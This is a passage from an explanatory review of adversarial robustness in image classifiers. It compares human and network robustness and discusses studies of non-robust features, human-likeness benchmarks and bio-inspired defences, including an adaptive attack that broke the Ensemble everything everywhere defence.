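Bartoldson and colleagues deny this, writing that people and networks would "by definition" fail on invalid images, except by chance. But that holds only for a classifier that labels images as people do. A nearest-neighbour classifier that stores the unaltered test photographs would get all 2,629 images right, including the 727, and the networks that Yang's group trained on those photographs did almost as well under attack. Both depend on seeing the test images beforehand, but they show that the labels themselves don't make a perfect score impossible.

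No classifier can get a perfect score on new photographs if some real photographs of horses and dogs are within 16 steps of each other. A picture that three people label "dog" might be close to a possible photograph of a dog, or it might be a strange artificial pattern that people also call a dog. Every classifier would have to fail on some of these images only in the first case.

A classifier that beats people on this benchmark could therefore exist, but it would have to label some images differently from them. Whether that is desirable depends on the classifier's purpose, and a score of 100% would be a defect if the goal is to label pictures the way people do.

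### The budget also comes from people

Researchers often justify a small budget by saying that people do not notice the change. Redgrave and Czajka tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each person looked at 50 images and said whether someone had altered each one. The images were ten photographs of birds and four attacked versions of each, with budgets of one, two, four and eight steps, all at 224 × 224 pixels.

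They also tested networks on CIFAR-10 at the same budgets, using AutoAttack. The table shows both sets of results side by side, although the images were different.

| Budget in brightness steps | Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained network, CIFAR-10 | How often people noticed the change, bird photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 83.9% | No change to notice |
| 1 | 37.5% | 80.1% | Almost never |
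| 2 | 5.6% | 76.0% | Less than half the time |
| 4 | 0.03% | 66.3% | More than half the time |
| 8 | 0.0% | 45.5% | Over 80% of the time |

People notice a change of eight steps, at least on large photographs. But the ordinary network had already lost most of its accuracy at one step, a change people almost never noticed. So the human advantage over ordinary networks does not come from the particular budget the benchmark uses.

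People can also notice a change to an image without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people with no time limit labelled images attacked with geometric masks and were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. But small changes can also mislead people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture where the audience saw two images, each altered by no more than eight steps, and chose the attacker's target class from a short list. An informal poll on two images is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Bartoldson's judges found.

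### Patterns that people do not use

A deeper objection is that any budget based on human eyesight favours people from the start. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supply the main evidence for it. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

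E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over all images x, with f scaled to average zero. The feature is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change δ:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

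To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas's team built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. They took a CIFAR-10 photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say "cat". They then made a small change to the photograph that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". A new network trained only on such pictures correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for random guessing.

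A little of that could come from visible features, if the change made the dog very slightly more cat-like. So the team repeated the experiment with a fixed rule under which all dogs, for instance, were labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would now call every real dog a cat, but the new network was still right on 43.7% of the test photographs. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that also go with cats in real photographs.

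Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a "human-centric phenomenon". The network uses patterns that predict the label, and people call this a mistake because they cannot see those patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the result, suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough to see them, or that people cannot take in a pattern spread thinly across a whole image.

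Prach and Lampert's ordinary network labelled 85% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly from their 2,560 weakest components alone. If an attacker could change the 512 strongest components freely but none of the others, this network's robust accuracy would still be 85%, because it never receives the strong components. People see hardly anything but the strong components, so the attacker could show them a ship in place of a frog. Under this attack budget, the network would be far more robust than people. No benchmark uses such a budget, because people would notice the changes.

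The objection does not apply to every attack. Ilyas's team acknowledge that other researchers have built adversarial examples with no useful patterns, so a network trained on them learns nothing about real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and proposes a way to distinguish them from attacks that use predictive features. It found that adversarially trained networks resist the bugs very well, but break down when an attack is allowed to change the image enough to alter the predictive features. When a bug fools a network, the network is making a plain mistake, regardless of what people can see.

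### A lock cut to fit a key

Doing well on the benchmark is no great achievement for people if they write the labels and also choose the budget. But the argument from human vision is only meant to show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Once the labels, norm and budget are fixed, whether such a classifier exists depends on the images and the possible functions, not on why people made those choices.

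Ilyas et al.'s theory allows for a classifier that is both accurate and robust. In their main example, which has two bell-shaped classes, a network has to give up some accuracy to become robust. In a very similar example, one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds another that is equally accurate but not robust, and only adversarial training finds the robust one.

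This objection weakens the comparison between people and networks. People appear to see robustly, and networks do not, partly because people were measured by their own standard, so the difference is not purely one of quality of vision. The objection also makes it less surprising that networks trained on labelled photographs fail, since the labels don't show which predictive patterns people want ignored. Ilyas and colleagues think researchers will have to build human preferences into training explicitly.

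The reply works only at an attack budget where people keep their answers, and eight steps on CIFAR-10 is too many. People would probably keep nearly all their answers at one or two steps, since they mostly don't see the change, but Bartoldson's judges labelled only images attacked with a budget of eight steps.

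## Whether robust networks classify as people do

Even if people see robustly, making a network see more as people do will give a robust classifier only if robustness and likeness to people go together. The argument from human vision does not show that they do, because a robust classifier need not resemble a person, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, does not.

Image changes designed using robustly trained networks often influence people's answers too, which is a reason to expect these networks to classify somewhat as people do. But adversarial training only constrains a network's answers on images close to photographs, because the changes it guards against are tiny compared with the distance between two photographs. If a picture of a lion is gradually changed into a picture of a ship, the correct label changes somewhere along the way, but the training doesn't determine where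 the network's label changes.

### Pictures that split two robust networks

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks change their label where people do. They took four ImageNet networks trained to resist changes of 4/255, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two based on self-attention (ViT-B and Swin-L). They then searched for pictures that two networks would confidently classify differently, such as "lion" by one and "container ship" by the other.

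Ordinary photographs would be a weak test of whether robust networks classify as people do, because good networks and people give the same answer to most of them. A picture that two networks label differently is a much stronger test, because if a person has to choose between the two labels, one network's label must differ from the person's.

Tal Golan, who also worked on the new study, tried this with two colleagues in 2020 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, changing the pixels directly. When an ordinary network and a robust one classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. But when both networks were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the images, so their answers were little evidence of where they place the boundary between two objects.

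To avoid this, Reznik's team made the pictures with BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet to generate images. Its inputs are a list of weights for the 1,000 classes and 128 numbers that vary the picture. The search adjusted the 128 numbers and the mix of two classes, so it could find only pictures that BigGAN can make. These do not always look natural, but all of them contain something like an object.

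For two networks f₁ and f₂ with target classes A and B, the search tried to make this quantity as small as possible:

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

Here f₁(A | x) is the probability f₁ gives to class A for the picture x. The sum is near zero only when each network gives its own target a probability near 100%. If one gives its target 99% and the other 1%, the sum is 4.6, so fooling one network is not enough to bring the sum near zero.

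The search method, CMA-ES, does not use gradients, so hiding its gradient does not protect a network. The method draws 22 candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones, and repeats this up to 500 times. The team produced three pictures for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, for a total of 1,008.

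Sixty people recruited online judged 168 pictures each, with no time limit. They chose between the two target classes for each picture and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each picture got ten judgements.

| Who predicts a person's choice | Which pictures | How often the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those aimed at that network | 48.6–51.3% |
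| Each of the four networks | Those aimed at two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks | All | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Another person | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | All | 85.9% |

For the pictures aimed at each network, the majority of the other nine people was right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the four networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, so ambiguous pictures do not explain the networks' poor scores. When Reznik and colleagues also took into account how confident people and networks were, the two convolutional networks tended weakly to favour the same answers as people.

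However, the design of the test forces part of the result. The two networks being compared always give opposite answers, so every person who agrees with one disagrees with the other, and the scores of the four networks must average 50%. The experiment found that no network did clearly better than the rest. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the networks, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which means the other three must have averaged less than 40%. So none of the four classifies these pictures as people do, but a score of 50% does not measure how common such failures are. Networks that differed from people on only a tiny share of all possible pictures could get the same score, because the search is designed to find those pictures.

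### Robust networks that nobody aimed at

The 17 further networks are a better guide to the usual size of the gap, because nobody had used them to make or choose the pictures and nothing tied their scores to 50%. Their average of 67.3% is a little over halfway from the 50% that guessing would give to the 81.3% agreement between two people. Two of these networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so resisting the same attacks has not led them to one shared way of classifying, whether or not that way is human.

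Across the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues also found no reliable link between agreement with people and robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy or size. With so few networks, they could easily have missed a moderate link.

The comparison still favours people somewhat. The team chose the pictures because robust networks disagreed on them, not because people did, and the 17 networks were trained in broadly similar ways to the four. A search that could target two particular people might find pictures on which they confidently disagree, and Reznik's team concedes that its experiment cannot rule this out.

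None of this is a failure of robustness, since the pictures were not small changes to photographs. A network could have perfect robust accuracy at 4/255 and still call a picture a ship when ten out of ten people see a lion. So even if human vision proves that a robust classifier exists, that classifier may not be one people would trust on unfamiliar pictures. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what the images of each class look like, instead of only how to tell classes apart. Such classifiers matched people's judgments better in Golan's earlier tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

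### Are networks that resemble people harder to fool?

Networks that classify more like people might still be more robust, even if making a network robust does not make it classify as people do. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel looked for such a link in 144 networks of many designs, using their scores on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare networks with biological vision. Neural benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex. Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers and mistakes with people's. Engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on distorted or unusual images, so they don't really test how closely a network resembles people.

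They then attacked every network with AutoAttack on ImageNet, using budgets of a quarter, a half and one brightness step. The usual ImageNet budget of four steps would have reduced most ordinary networks' accuracy to about 0%, making it impossible to compare them. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average score accounts for.

| Average score on | Quarter step | Half step | One step |
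|---|---|---|---|
| Neural benchmarks | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural benchmarks | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering benchmarks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The link between how human-like a network is on average and how well it performs under attack is weak at a quarter step and almost absent at one step. Average human-likeness therefore barely helps predict how a network will perform under a stronger attack.

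Some individual benchmarks tracked robust accuracy better. At the largest budget, the neural benchmark that tracked it best compares networks with recordings of how V2, the second area of the visual cortex, responds to natural textures. Tests of shape bias, which use the same kind of mixed shape-and-texture pictures as the experiment by Lu and colleagues, also remained positively linked to robust accuracy. Many behavioural benchmarks and several neural ones based on brain scans were negatively linked to it at the two larger budgets.

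Hoak and colleagues call the best benchmarks strong predictors, which seems generous. The scale on their correlation chart runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation. With 105 benchmarks, about five would also reach the usual 5% significance level by chance if none had a real correlation.

The researchers hope that training networks to do well on these benchmarks will make them more robust. But their sample includes adversarially trained networks and networks trained to rely on shape, so the training method could have raised both scores. Lu's experiment is better evidence, because the team changed the training and saw both rise together. Training networks to rely on shape, as people do, therefore seems more promising than training them to resemble people overall.

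### Masks that people see through

People do much better than most networks at classifying images altered in some ways that go far beyond what the usual benchmarks allow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on changes such as odd colours, blur, artistic styles and half-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture.

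The six people in this study whose accuracy stayed above 93% on masked images saw only one of these patterns. They classified pictures from ten ImageNet classes, 25 at each of four opacities. At the highest opacity, about 50%, the best of five networks got about 13% of the pictures wrong. An ordinary ResNet50 already did poorly at the lowest. The researchers chose this pattern because it had reduced some of the networks' accuracy the most, which gave people an advantage.

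A half-opaque pattern can change a pixel value by up to about 128 brightness steps, and the study sets no limit on the size of a change. If the pattern changes the values in a 224 × 224 image by 50 steps on average, its ℓ2 size is at least 76, more than twice the budget of 30 at which Gaziv's attacks changed about 90% of people's answers. People still recognize an object when a large change looks like a pattern in front of it, but a much smaller change misleads them if it alters how the object itself looks.

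The masks also don't test the worst case, which is what makes robust accuracy hard to achieve. Nobody searched for the worst possible pattern for each picture, or for patterns that would confuse people. The 93% is an average over one fixed kind of change, so it does not support the premise that people's answers stay the same under every change within a budget. It does show that people have a kind of robustness many networks lack.

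More training data would close this gap slowly. Across all the kinds of change, attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often on networks trained on ten times as many images, and about 13 points less often on networks with ten times as many weights. Larger networks also tend to be trained on more data, and when the researchers separated the two effects, the benefit of ten times as much data shrank to half a point.

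Training directly on masks worked much better. A ResNet50 trained on one pattern came close to human performance on another pattern with the same colours. But networks trained this way did not generalise to new colour schemes, whereas people needed no such training.

### Building in parts of human vision

Several teams have copied features of biological vision into networks, hoping to make them robust. In 2020, Joel Dapello, James DiCarlo and colleagues built VOneBlock, a fixed first layer modelled on the primary visual cortex, where the brain begins to detect edges. Its filters respond to stripes of various widths and angles, with settings taken from recordings in macaques. The layer also adds random noise to imitate the irregular firing of neurons. The team reported that networks with this layer were about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

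Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255, which is 16 times the strength of the original attacks. Under projected gradient descent, an ordinary network was right 0% of the time, the network with VOneBlock 9.5%, and an adversarially trained network 31.5%. VOneBlock therefore still helped a little, but the network with it did no better than guessing among ten classes.

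The VOneBlock network scored 27.6% on AutoAttack, which is supposed to be the tougher test. The network's random noise probably interfered with some of the attacks, so the lower figure is the one that matters. Hoak and colleagues left seven VOneBlock networks out of their study for a similar reason. AutoAttack could not run properly on them because of gradient masking, which means that their gradients were obscured.

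Su and Kempe then replaced the copied filters with a standard mathematical transform that splits an image into patterns of different sizes and directions, and added plain random noise. In their own tests, robust accuracy rose to 24.8%, although ordinary accuracy fell from 59% to 46%. So the robustness does not seem to come from the monkey measurements. This does not count against human vision, because VOneBlock copies only one early stage of a long pathway, and Su and Kempe attached it to a very small network.

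Other teams have imitated foveation, the loss of sharp vision away from the centre of gaze. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) add noise to each picture, then blur it and weaken its colours more with distance from a chosen point. To label a picture, their network combines five such views, centred on places where a person would probably look. They report accuracy 12 to 25 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's on attacked and otherwise degraded images.

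Those are the developers' own figures, although they took precautions against gradient masking. They also found that adversarial training protects better against attacks, while their method works better on images with strong blur, noise or similar damage. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, which tested filters of several sizes and uneven sampling of the image, reports improved robustness to small perturbations but not to large ones.

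The boldest claim came from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, without adversarial training. Its network receives copies of a picture at four resolutions, each with random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour, to imitate the tiny, constant movements of the eye. The network makes a separate prediction from each of many layers and combines them by a rule that limits the influence of any single layer, since an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected.

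When researchers let an attack change an image freely, the result looked to people like the attacker's target. They took this as a good sign because they hypothesized that a network is robust if attacks on it typically make sense to people.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network from the published code and measured 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, somewhat below the original paper's best figure. They then designed an attack for this particular defence. They replaced the combining rule with a plain average, which gives a much more useful gradient, and transferred the resulting images to the real network. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of each picture so that the noise would not misdirect the attack. Robust accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from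 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Their first version had claimed nearly 0%, but a programming error had let changes build up over 20 rounds to as much as 160/255. Fort found the error, and in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* he gives a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the network. The corrected evaluation used only 100 test images per dataset, so its figures are rough, but a fall of about 50 points on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be due to chance.

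Fort adds that successful attacks on his network often also change what people see, and that such attacks should perhaps not count as failures. Some attacks surely do change what people see, but this is unlikely to explain most of the network's loss of accuracy. At the same budget on CIFAR-10, attacks on the much more robust network from Bartoldson's team lowered human accuracy by only six or seven points. Zhang and colleagues also inspected their own attacked images and found that only some of the changes made sense to people. A network can therefore have gradients that look meaningful to people and still fail on most images under attack.
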